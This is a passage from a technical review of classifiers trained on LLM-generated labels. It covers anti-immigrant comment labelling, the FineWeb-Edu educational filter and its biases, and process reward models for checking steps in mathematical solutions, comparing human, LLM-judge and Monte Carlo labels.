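| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.730 |

Three of the four student models did as well with 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels as with 3,800 crowdworker labels, and the fourth did better. With the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four did better than with the crowdworker labels, at about a tenth of the cost. But german-bert got worse with more GPT-5.2 labels, and Qwen3.5's labels worked roughly as well as the crowdworkers' only with the larger set.

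The human training labels were less reliable here than in the cybersecurity study. A single crowdworker labelled each training comment, and alpha among the crowdworkers was between 0.43 and 0.49 on comments that several labelled. The test labels were more reliable because they were majority votes. An LLM would be an equally good source of training labels if it matched the majority about as well as one crowdworker did.

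The gap closed in the study that compared a strong LLM's labels with single labels from crowdworkers on a subjective task, but remained in the study that compared a weaker LLM's labels with expert labels on texts the experts agreed on. Neither study shows how labels from GPT-5.2 or a newer model would compare with carefully checked expert labels.

GPT-5.2 also labelled more comments anti-immigrant when Hakimi and colleagues asked it one question instead of two (30% versus 22%). It tended to flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone, much as GPT-4 had flagged speeches that mentioned foreign countries. Among comments about welfare and economic competition, its anti-immigrant rate was 29 percentage points above the human rate with one question and less than one point above it with two. Students trained on 3,800 of the single-question labels scored 0.018 to 0.050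 lower in macro-F1 than those trained on two-question labels. With the full set, the difference between the two prompts was at most 0.021.

### When human labels are scarce

Many projects can't afford 1,000 human labels, so the relevant comparison for them is a student trained on fewer. When Pangakis and Wolken trained BERT on 250 human labels, its median F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.59 when they trained it on 1,000 GPT-4 labels. A random sample of 250 texts may contain only a handful of examples of a rare category, and some students trained on so few examples never predicted that category.

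In *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes towards homeless people, training a small model on 48,389 GPT-4.1 labels instead of a small human-labelled set raised its average macro-F1 from 0.25 to 0.35, which is still too low for most uses. The paper presents the result as evidence that the method is feasible, but warns that the small model inherits GPT-4.1's biases.

More LLM labels don't always produce a clear gain. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained models to match texts with the relevant international accounting rules, using either 1,616 human-labelled pairs or 4,930 pairs on which several LLMs agreed. The models trained on human labels did better on rules that appeared in training, and those trained on LLM labels did better on new rules. The paper concludes that the larger number of LLM labels outweighed their errors, but all the confidence intervals overlapped, and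 the test included only 25 new rules.

A project with few human labels should probably reserve them for testing, as *Knowing Before Saying* did with its classifier for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier was a probe, which takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of text. Before Llama began to answer a mathematics problem, the probe predicted whether Llama would solve it. For each of three datasets, the study trained the probe on about 10,000 GPT-4o mini labels and tested it on 1,000 human labels. The probe was right 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not train a probe on human labels, so it doesn't show how much using LLM labels reduced accuracy.

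### Errors that pass from annotator to student

Student classifiers trained on labels from LLMs of similar quality can make opposite kinds of errors. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) used three open LLMs to find sentences in research papers that make a claim about a method, task or dataset. Students trained on labels from Gemma 4 31B had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.95, almost the same as Gemma's own 0.77 and 0.96. Students trained on labels from Qwen3.6 27B had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71. Their F1 scores were close, at 0.85 for Gemma's students and 0.81 for Qwen's, even though Gemma's students flagged far more sentences.

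Training on the majority vote of Gemma, Qwen and a third LLM, Mistral Small 3.2, offset these tendencies and raised F1 to 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a student trained only on the small human-labelled set. The vote worked because the LLMs rarely made the same mistake. Only two of the 113 claims were missed by all three, and only two of the 181 other sentences were wrongly flagged by all three.

Some bias remained after the vote. The student trained on the voted labels found 89% of the claims in the results and later sections of papers, but only 62% of those in abstracts and conclusions. Verma and colleagues think it learned this bias from the LLMs, since Qwen was also much weaker on abstracts and conclusions. Anyone using the student to collect a paper's main findings would miss many of them, despite its high F1.

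Hakimi and colleagues found a similar problem in comments about border control. GPT-5.2 labelled these comments anti-immigrant 49 percentage points more often than human annotators did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Splitting the prompt into two questions did not fix the problem. It barely affected the student models' overall scores, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would miss it.

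Across the whole test set, GPT-5.2's students and students trained on human labels both made roughly two false positives for every missed comment, while Qwen3.5's students made more than three. But the students of both LLMs were more confident when they were wrong. Students trained on human labels gave 2% to 14% of their mistakes a probability above 0.9, depending on the student, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's students and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence comments to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of the LLM students' mistakes. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the LLMs' students also had 6.5 times as much training data, which can make a model more confident.

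## Web pages scored for educational value: the FineWeb-Edu filter

A classifier trained on LLM labels can also filter the text that a new language model learns from. Its mistakes then affect the new model, even though that model is never trained on the labels. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents one such filter in detail. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 96 snapshots of the public web. A classifier reduced it to FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3 trillion tokens that scored as most educational.

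### From LLM scores to a filter

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored about 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5. Its prompt set out five criteria, each worth one point.

| Point | What the page has to offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Material related to education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other content |
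| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, presented coherently if not completely |
| 4 | Highly relevant teaching material up to grade-school level, in a clear and consistent style |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material for that level, easy to follow and free of anything complex or off-topic |

Llama had to justify its total score in up to 100 words before giving it. Penedo and colleagues based the criteria on educational value for schoolchildren so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

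The student model that scored the rest of FineWeb is very simple. An existing embedding model turns a page into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The classifier is a linear regression on those numbers:

score = b + w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + … + wₖ · eₖ

Here e₁ to eₖ are the numbers in the embedding. Penedo and colleagues fitted b and the weights to about 410,000 of Llama's scores and left the embedding model unchanged. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours.

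The filter rounds each page's score to a whole number and keeps pages with 3 or more, so a score of about 2.5 is enough. Hugging Face's preview of the dataset includes a list of blog categories with post counts, which scored 2.64, and an explanation of how a "Chinese pregnancy calendar" predicts a baby's sex, which scored 3.13.

### What the 82% F1 measures

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier reached an F1 of 82% at the threshold of 3. They measured this against Llama's scores on about 50,000 pages held out from training, and they used the same pages to pick the final version of the classifier. They used no human scores, so the 82% shows how well the classifier predicts Llama's scores. The same kind of circular test made the model trained on GPT-4's labels look better at finding cognitive distortions.

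The figure also seems to be an average over the kept and discarded pages. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* has a detailed confusion matrix for 46,867 held-out pages, which reduces to this:

| | Llama: 3 or more | Llama: below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: 3 or more | 2,679 | 834 | 3,513 |
| Classifier: below 3 | 1,660 | 41,694 | 43,354 |
| Total | 4,339 | 42,528 | 46,867 |

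About a quarter of the pages that the classifier keeps are ones Llama would have rejected (precision 0.76), and it discards 38% of the pages Llama would have kept (recall 0.62). F1 is only 0.68 for kept pages, compared with 0.97 for discarded pages. The average of the two is 0.83, close to the published figure. Most of the wrongly kept pages are near misses, since Llama gave 764 of the 834 a score of 2.

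### How the threshold shapes the data

Few web pages score highly, so moving the threshold by one point greatly changes the dataset. The percentages below come from the same held-out pages.

| Minimum score | Pages Llama would keep | Pages the classifier keeps | Tokens kept from FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 5.4 trillion |
| 3 | 9.3% | 7.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | not released |

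The threshold of 3 was a compromise. In short training runs described in *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's longer report on the project, higher thresholds raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but considerably lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Even a threshold of 3 slightly lowered the HellaSwag score in a longer run.

A fixed threshold also makes the dataset depend on how high the LLM annotator tends to score. If Llama had given every page one more point, a threshold of 3 would have kept 31% of pages instead of 9%. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it averaged Llama's scores with those of two Mixtral models. One Mixtral model gave higher scores, which raised the averages, and language models trained on the filtered pages were worse. Hugging Face suspects that more low-quality pages got through. If the threshold stayed at 3, raising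 it might have fixed this, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether the averaged labels ranked pages better or worse than Llama's.

### Benchmark gains and their costs

To test the filter, Penedo and colleagues trained language models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The filtered data raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. Guessing would give about 25% on either test. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed 38 billion tokens to reach 33.6% on MMLU, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion.

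The filtered data did not help with every kind of text. Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over all tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
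|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia: mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia: sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on academic text and worse on social media, as the scoring criteria would suggest. The decline on tweets was surprisingly large, particularly for African American-aligned English, where perplexity more than doubled. When building FineWeb, Hugging Face had avoided filters that favor text resembling Wikipedia because they tend to remove text in certain dialects. The educational filter may have had a similar effect, although it also removed much informal writing of every kind.

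### How people score the same pages

Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu's scores with human ones, which the FineWeb-Edu project had not done. Their paper, *Judging Quality Across Languages*, presents JQL, a method for building similar filters in many languages. They took 511 pages that Llama had scored for FineWeb-Edu, 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and the 11 available with a 5. Fifteen members of their lab, including some of the paper's authors, scored the pages using Llama's prompt as their codebook. Each page received three human scores.

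The annotators attended a training session because some people in an untrained pilot had misunderstood the task. Their scores still varied considerably. At least two of the three annotators gave the same score on 78.5% of pages, but three people choosing among six scores at random would do so 44% of the time. On 14% of pages, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. Ali and colleagues looked at the pages with the most disagreement and found that the educational value of these pages was subjective.

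They compared LLMs with people using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two annotators rank the pages and is 1 when the order is identical. They then trained small classifiers on the scores of three LLMs, much as Penedo and colleagues had done. On translations of the 511 pages into 35 languages, these classifiers had average correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with the human scores, slightly higher than those of the LLMs that had labelled their training data. The correlation would probably be lower on random web pages, because Llama gave 57% of those a score of 1, and pages of similar quality are harder to rank than a sample spread evenly from bad to good.

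Gemma 3 27B was among the best models at ranking pages, but it tended to score them about one point higher than people did, so its F1 on the exact scores was among the worst. Ali and colleagues therefore keep a fixed percentage of pages rather than all pages above a fixed threshold such as "3 or more". Language models trained on the top 30% of Spanish pages performed about equally well whether the ranking used Gemma's scale or Llama's.

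Keeping only a top percentage of pages corrects for an LLM that scores every page too high by the same amount, but not for one that overscores only certain kinds of pages, because those pages move up the ranking.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

One such kind might be pages that look like encyclopedia articles. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this by having Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages as Wikipedia-style text. They prompted it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

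The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures) rose above the threshold. This is a large effect for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of pages, and it shows that a modest change in the average score can matter when a filter uses a cut-off. One page, a customer's account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, rose from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass, after Qwen turned it into an impersonal article headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". A lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, hardly changed.

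Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 domains, such as science, and books and literature. Average scores rose in all 26, so the effect is not limited to subjects people usually read about in encyclopedias.

Part of the rise may be legitimate, since the scoring criteria reward coherence and a clear, consistent style, and a rewritten page may well be easier to learn from. But that doesn't explain why a tea review should pass as school material. There was no comparison with pages that Qwen rewrote in another style, so the classifier may give higher scores to tidy, LLM-written prose in general rather than to Wikipedia's style in particular. The perplexity results suggest that subject matters as well as style. The models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu were almost equally good on Wikipedia articles as a whole, but the FineWeb-Edu model was better on science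 and worse on sport and games.

To find out whether the problem began with the LLM's labels, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 pages using the original prompt, with three students per page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the original annotator.

This figure doesn't estimate the gap for the web at large. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, and these pages are probably the most likely to have misleading scores. They also spread the sample evenly over Llama's scores, which can create a gap even if Llama is unbiased. Suppose that Llama and people both average 1.3 on random pages, but that when Llama scores pages one point above its average, people score them only 0.7 points above theirs, because some of Llama's high scores are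 too high by chance. In a sample spread evenly from 0 to 5, Llama's average is 2.5 and the human average is 1.3 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 2.14. Spreading the sample evenly would then produce a gap of 0.36 points by itself, nearly half of what the study found.

The JQL results also suggest that 0.77 is too high for ordinary pages. Ali and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's scores aligned well with those of their trained annotators. But the two studies used different versions of Llama and different people, so comparing them can't establish how generous the original Llama 3's scores were.

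### What the classifier inherited and what it added

The classifier scores pages on school subjects higher because Llama did, following its prompt. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. If Llama overrated certain pages, the classifier would have learned to overrate them too, because training gives weight to any feature that raises Llama's scores, whether or not people value it.

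Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace much of the classifier's weakness to Llama, but they didn't test whether Llama itself gives higher scores to rewritten pages. Having Llama score both versions of each page would test this. If Llama scored the rewritten versions about 0.30 higher, as the classifier did on average, the classifier probably learned the preference from Llama. If Llama scored both versions the same, the preference came from the classifier.

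NVIDIA trained one of the study's two other classifiers on the same pages and with the same embedding model as FineWeb-Edu's, but with labels from Mixtral 8x22B instead of Llama. Rewriting raised the average score from NVIDIA's classifier by 0.43 points, compared with 0.30 for FineWeb-Edu's. The labels must account for this difference, unless the training procedures also differed in some important way. The increase common to both classifiers could come from a preference that the two LLMs share, or from the embedding model.

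On the held-out pages, the classifier's average score was almost the same as Llama's, at about 1.3, but it gave fewer extreme scores. Llama gave 932 pages a 4 or 5, while the classifier gave only 488 pages those scores. A regression model learns to predict roughly the average score of similar pages, which pulls the scores of unusual pages towards the middle. As a result, the threshold of 3 excluded 45% of the pages Llama had scored 3, compared with 13% of those it had scored 4 or 5.

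The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, so whether a long page passes depends entirely on its opening. Ali and colleagues found that letting their classifiers read up to 8,192 tokens raised the correlation with human scores by about 0.07.

The JQL classifiers ranked pages slightly better than the LLMs that labeled their training data, partly because they could give fractional scores while the LLMs used whole numbers. Training on many labels probably also averaged out some of the LLMs' random mistakes, but not any preference they had for a certain style. Hugging Face warns that its FineWeb-Edu classifier may rely too much on whether a page looks academic when giving high scores.

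### Why benchmark scores can rise anyway

These doubts are compatible with the large gains on MMLU and ARC, because a filter only has to be better than no filter to improve the training data. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 web pages would help a language model answer test questions, and a filter keeps 80 pages, 40 of them helpful. Half of the kept pages are useless, and the filter has discarded 60% of the helpful ones. But the share of helpful pages has risen from 10% to 50%, so a model trained on the same number of tokens gets five times as much helpful text. The gain is the same whether the filter selected those pages for their educational value, their subject or their tidy paragraphs.

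The tests also resemble the material the filter selects. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, and the prompt specified grade-school material, so any filter that favours school subjects should help with ARC. Hugging Face then chose the threshold partly by its effect on such tests. The gains are real and suggest that the kept pages help with school-type questions, but they don't show that people would consider those pages educational.

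Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, which adapts two English filters to more than 100 languages. One is the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The other, from a project called DCLM, selects text that resembles instructions and doesn't measure educational value. The table gives the average accuracy on nine benchmarks of language models trained on the top 10% of pages ranked by each filter, or on pages that had passed only simple rule-based filters.

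| Size of language model | Rule-based filters only | Educational filter | Instruction filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 38.5% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion weights | 44.0% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| 8 billion weights | 52.9% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

The two filters produced similar gains, with the educational filter ahead for the smallest model and the instruction filter slightly ahead for the others. If both work about equally well, a higher benchmark score isn't enough to conclude that either filter measures what its name suggests.

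Sabolčec and colleagues trained their own classifier on scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. An LLM first translated about 5 million pages into English, the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the translations, and the new classifier learned to predict those scores from the original pages. Its training labels thus derive from Llama's scores through the FineWeb-Edu classifier, with no human labels at any stage. They found that the adaptation did not introduce regional or cultural bias of its own, but they add that this depends on the original classifier being unbiased. A preference for Wikipedia-style pages in the English classifier could therefore affect how pages in a hundred languages are scored.

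## Checking steps in mathematical solutions: three sources of labels compared

A step in a mathematical solution is usually either right or wrong, whereas the educational value of a web page is partly a matter of opinion. Experts can therefore establish which step labels are correct, and researchers can test models trained on different labels against the same standard.

A process reward model takes a problem and a step-by-step solution and scores each step, usually with the probability that the step is correct. Other reward models score only the whole answer, and many of those used for chatbots learn from preferences between answers. Developers use process reward models to pick the best of several solutions, guide a search for a solution, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

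### Three ways to label a step

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers had to match the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test. Most of the solutions are incorrect, but many of their steps are right.

An LLM judge can do the same job when prompted to check each paragraph of a solution in turn and stop at the first error.

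Monte Carlo estimation, the method of *Math-Shepherd* (2023), requires only the correct final answer to each problem. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of these continuations reach that answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations per step. Their "hard" label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and their "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

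A wrong step can easily get a positive label this way. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an attempt to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The attempt correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, then applies the false rule cos θ = cos (180° − θ) and arrives at cos 28°. The correct answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos (360° − 208°) = cos 152°.

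Suppose a model continues this solution eight times from the false rule. Seven continuations give the answer 28. In the eighth, the model finds that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, goes back to 208° and gets 152. The hard label for the false rule is then "correct", and the soft label is 1/8.

If each continuation succeeds with probability s, the chance of a positive hard label is

P(label is "correct") = 1 − (1 − s)⁸

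A wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten has a 57% chance of being labeled "correct". A correct step in a problem so hard that the model succeeds only one time in twenty has a 34% chance, so it will probably be labeled "wrong". Whether the step is right affects the label only through s, the model's success rate from that step, which also depends on how hard the problem is and how good the model is at solving it.

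### Testing whether a model can find the error

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions written by 12 language models. The problems come from four datasets that range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or marked the whole solution as correct. They ignored steps after the first error because it is debatable whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong number is itself an error.

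Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined them. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer, and discarded about 30%. Even though the experts could see a reference solution, the first three had agreed on only 48% of the kept Omni-MATH solutions that contain an error. The test labels are therefore probably reliable, but the test is missing some of the hardest cases.

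ProcessBench has its own version of F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies instead of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · A_error · A_correct / (A_error + A_correct)

A_error is the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the step with the first error, and A_correct is the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error. A model that never reported an error would score 0.

### The Qwen team's comparison

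Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. They tested the resulting process reward models on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks. To pick a solution, they multiplied each solution's step scores and took the one with the highest product.

| Training labels | Training examples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when picking the best of eight |
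|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best model for finding errors and the worst for picking answers, and Monte Carlo labels did the reverse.

The ProcessBench result is stronger than the result for picking answers. The three models differ widely on ProcessBench, but only one percentage point separates the best and worst at picking answers. More than two-thirds of that point comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven benchmarks, and without it the gap is about 0.4 points. All three models did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

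The comparison with human labels also has a confound, so their 10-point lead over LLM labels can't be credited to the labels alone. The judge and the Monte Carlo method labelled the same 860,000 responses, so the labels should account for the 6.4-point difference in F1 between them. The human labels cover a different, smaller set of solutions, all to problems from MATH. Having less data should have put the human-label model at a disadvantage, but PRM800K's many faulty solutions may have given it more errors to learn from.

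That lead also depends on the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2 on ProcessBench in Zheng and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early and now long outdated reasoning model, scored 87.9. Labels from a judge as good as o1-mini might well have produced a better student than PRM800K did.

### Why the order reverses

Monte Carlo labels teach a model to predict whether a solution will eventually succeed. On easy problems, but not hard ones, this is nearly the same as predicting whether the steps are right. The accuracies on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench fit this explanation.

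| Training labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo student has the highest F1 of the three. On Omni-MATH, it finds few of the errors and wrongly rejects nearly half of the correct solutions, which would happen if it gave low scores to any step in a problem that looks too hard to finish. The judge's student instead accepts almost everything.

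The Monte Carlo bias doesn't always run in the same direction, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the older *Math-Shepherd* labels, the student accepted 95% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the errors. The two datasets differ in their problems and in the models used to continue the solutions, and either difference could have changed which mistakes the labels contain.

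Picking the best of eight answers tests a different skill, because a pick counts as right if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A model that is good at finding errors will rate these solutions lower and may do worse on this test as a result. On the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the student trained on human labels found the error 38% of the time on average, and the one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found it 4% of the time.

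The scoring rule probably hid part of the Monte Carlo student's advantage. Multiplying the step scores is a reasonable way to judge a whole solution if each score is the probability that its step is correct, but it makes little sense if each score is the chance of eventual success, because it penalizes longer solutions. A solution with a steady 90% chance of success would score 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten. Zhang and colleagues found that Monte Carlo students picked answers better when only the last step's score counted, while the product or the minimum worked better for students trained on the other two kinds of labels.

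Four of the process reward models released by other teams, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Most errors in ProcessBench occur early, so these models were probably checking the answer more than the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning their models to pick answers. The labels alone may be enough to cause it, since there is usually nothing left to continue by the final step, and a Monte Carlo label there depends only on whether the answer is right.

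### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if the judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels have the first error at the same step, or if neither set has an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A student trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

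The filter works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A judge overlooks a plausible false rule, while a Monte Carlo label is wrong when the model recovers from an error or can't finish a hard problem. The methods will sometimes make the same mistake, but there is rarely a reason for both to pick the same wrong step. The filter may also remove many hard problems, because both methods are least reliable on them.

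For their released model, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-weight version reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and picked the right answer 67.6% of the time. It did better on both tests than the student trained on human labels, and it was better at finding errors than the much larger judge that had checked its training labels.

They also tried stricter Monte Carlo rules, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. Both test scores fell as the requirement rose. A stricter rule relabels all steps with few successes as wrong, including correct steps in hard problems. But a single success in eight is weak evidence that a step is right, and labeling such steps correct can also cause problems. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of problems that combine text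 and images, reports that positive labels based on very few successes act like flipped labels and harm training. Leaving these steps out may be safer than giving them either label.

### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

More recent work tries to repair the labels instead of discarding them. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, first measured how often Monte Carlo labels matched human labels on steps from PRM800K. They matched 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model that continued the solutions. Larger models barely helped, with general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights reaching 61%, 61% and 63%. *Math-Shepherd* had reported 86%, but on the easier GSM8K problems.

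Xie and colleagues made two corrections. In the first, an LLM checks whether each successful continuation reached the answer by rejecting the step being labelled. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success. In the cosine example, this check would exclude the eighth continuation, and the false rule would get the label "wrong".

The second correction happens during training. The student scores every step in its training data, and where its score r differs from the label y by more than a set amount, r replaces y. The researchers then retrain the student on the revised labels and repeat the process.

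| Training labels (same 128,000 solutions) | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the first correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After both corrections | 57.4 | 75.9% |

All three students learned from the same solutions, so this comparison avoids the confound in the Qwen team's comparison. Better step labels also made the students better at picking answers, so the reversal does not always occur. However, even the best student only matched a majority vote, which was right 75.8% of the time.

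The first correction raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the model that Xie and colleagues used to make their training labels, but the student's F1 rose by 14 points. This is probably because the removed mistakes were systematic, in that they all trained the student to accept errors that a capable model can recover from.

The remaining mistakes seem to be systematic too. On Omni-MATH, the two corrections raised the share of errors found from 13% to 33%, but the share of correct solutions accepted rose only from 55% to 62%. On OlympiadBench, the share of correct solutions accepted hardly changed. The student still rejected about four in ten correct solutions to hard problems. A student that has learned this error will score the mislabelled steps the same way the labels do, so comparing its scores with the labels won't reveal them.

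In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this bias more directly by comparing Monte Carlo labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels tended to place the first error too early in problems the continuing model could rarely solve. In problems it could usually solve, they more often placed the error too late, typically by a few steps.

Their method therefore takes into account how often the model solves the problem from scratch. If c is the share of successful continuations from a step and S is the share of successful attempts at the whole problem, then

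adjusted label = min(c / S, 1)

Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time. If two of eight continuations from some step succeed, c is also 0.25 and the adjusted label is 1, because the step has not made success less likely. Ding and colleagues apply the adjustment to the steps just before the apparent error, where the labels are least certain, and leave out problems the model rarely solves. Their student's F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1 with labels from a model of only 1.5 billion weights and no stronger judge.

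### Learning steps from final answers

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, found a larger reversal of the same kind. A student trained on part of PRM800K had an F1 of 56.6 on ProcessBench and picked the right answer 69.1% of the time. A student trained with every step labeled by the solution's final outcome had an F1 of 37.6 but picked the right answer 73.9% of the time. The two students again learned from different solutions, which confounds the comparison of their labels.

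Over half of the gap in picking answers comes from one of the six models that wrote the solutions, a version of Qwen3 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models like this one often make a mistake and then correct it. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first error, so a student trained on their labels has few examples of corrected mistakes to learn from and may keep giving a solution low scores after the error is corrected.

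Gan and colleagues' own method allows for recovery. For each step t, the student estimates a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability p that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) · βₜ

In the cosine example, p might start at 1 and fall to 0.1 at the step that introduces the false rule, where α is 0.9. If a later step rejects the rule, with α = 0 and β = 0.8, p rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Human labels can provide a training target for p at any step. Outcome labels provide one only for the last p, but that value depends on every earlier α and β, so training adjusts those too.

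With outcome labels alone, this student reached an F1 of 56.2, compared with 37.6 for the student trained with the outcome copied onto every step. It was also slightly better at picking answers. Much of the damage in the reversal therefore seems to come from treating a label for the whole solution as a label for each step. Training on both kinds of label raised F1 to 65.8 and accuracy at picking answers to 74.4%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly trains a model to write out a judgement of every step before predicting the outcome, and rewards only the prediction.

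Gan and colleagues also tested a student that labelled steps with its own predictions whenever it was at least 90% confident. Its F1 was 2.1. Xie and colleagues' students also learned from their own scores, but only after a full round of training on labels that an LLM had cleaned.

### Labels without people or an answer key

Two other methods don't use the correct final answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) has an LLM check every step several times and combines the verdicts. A student model trained on these labels had an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly higher than the 66.4 for a student model trained on labels from a process that had access to the correct answers.

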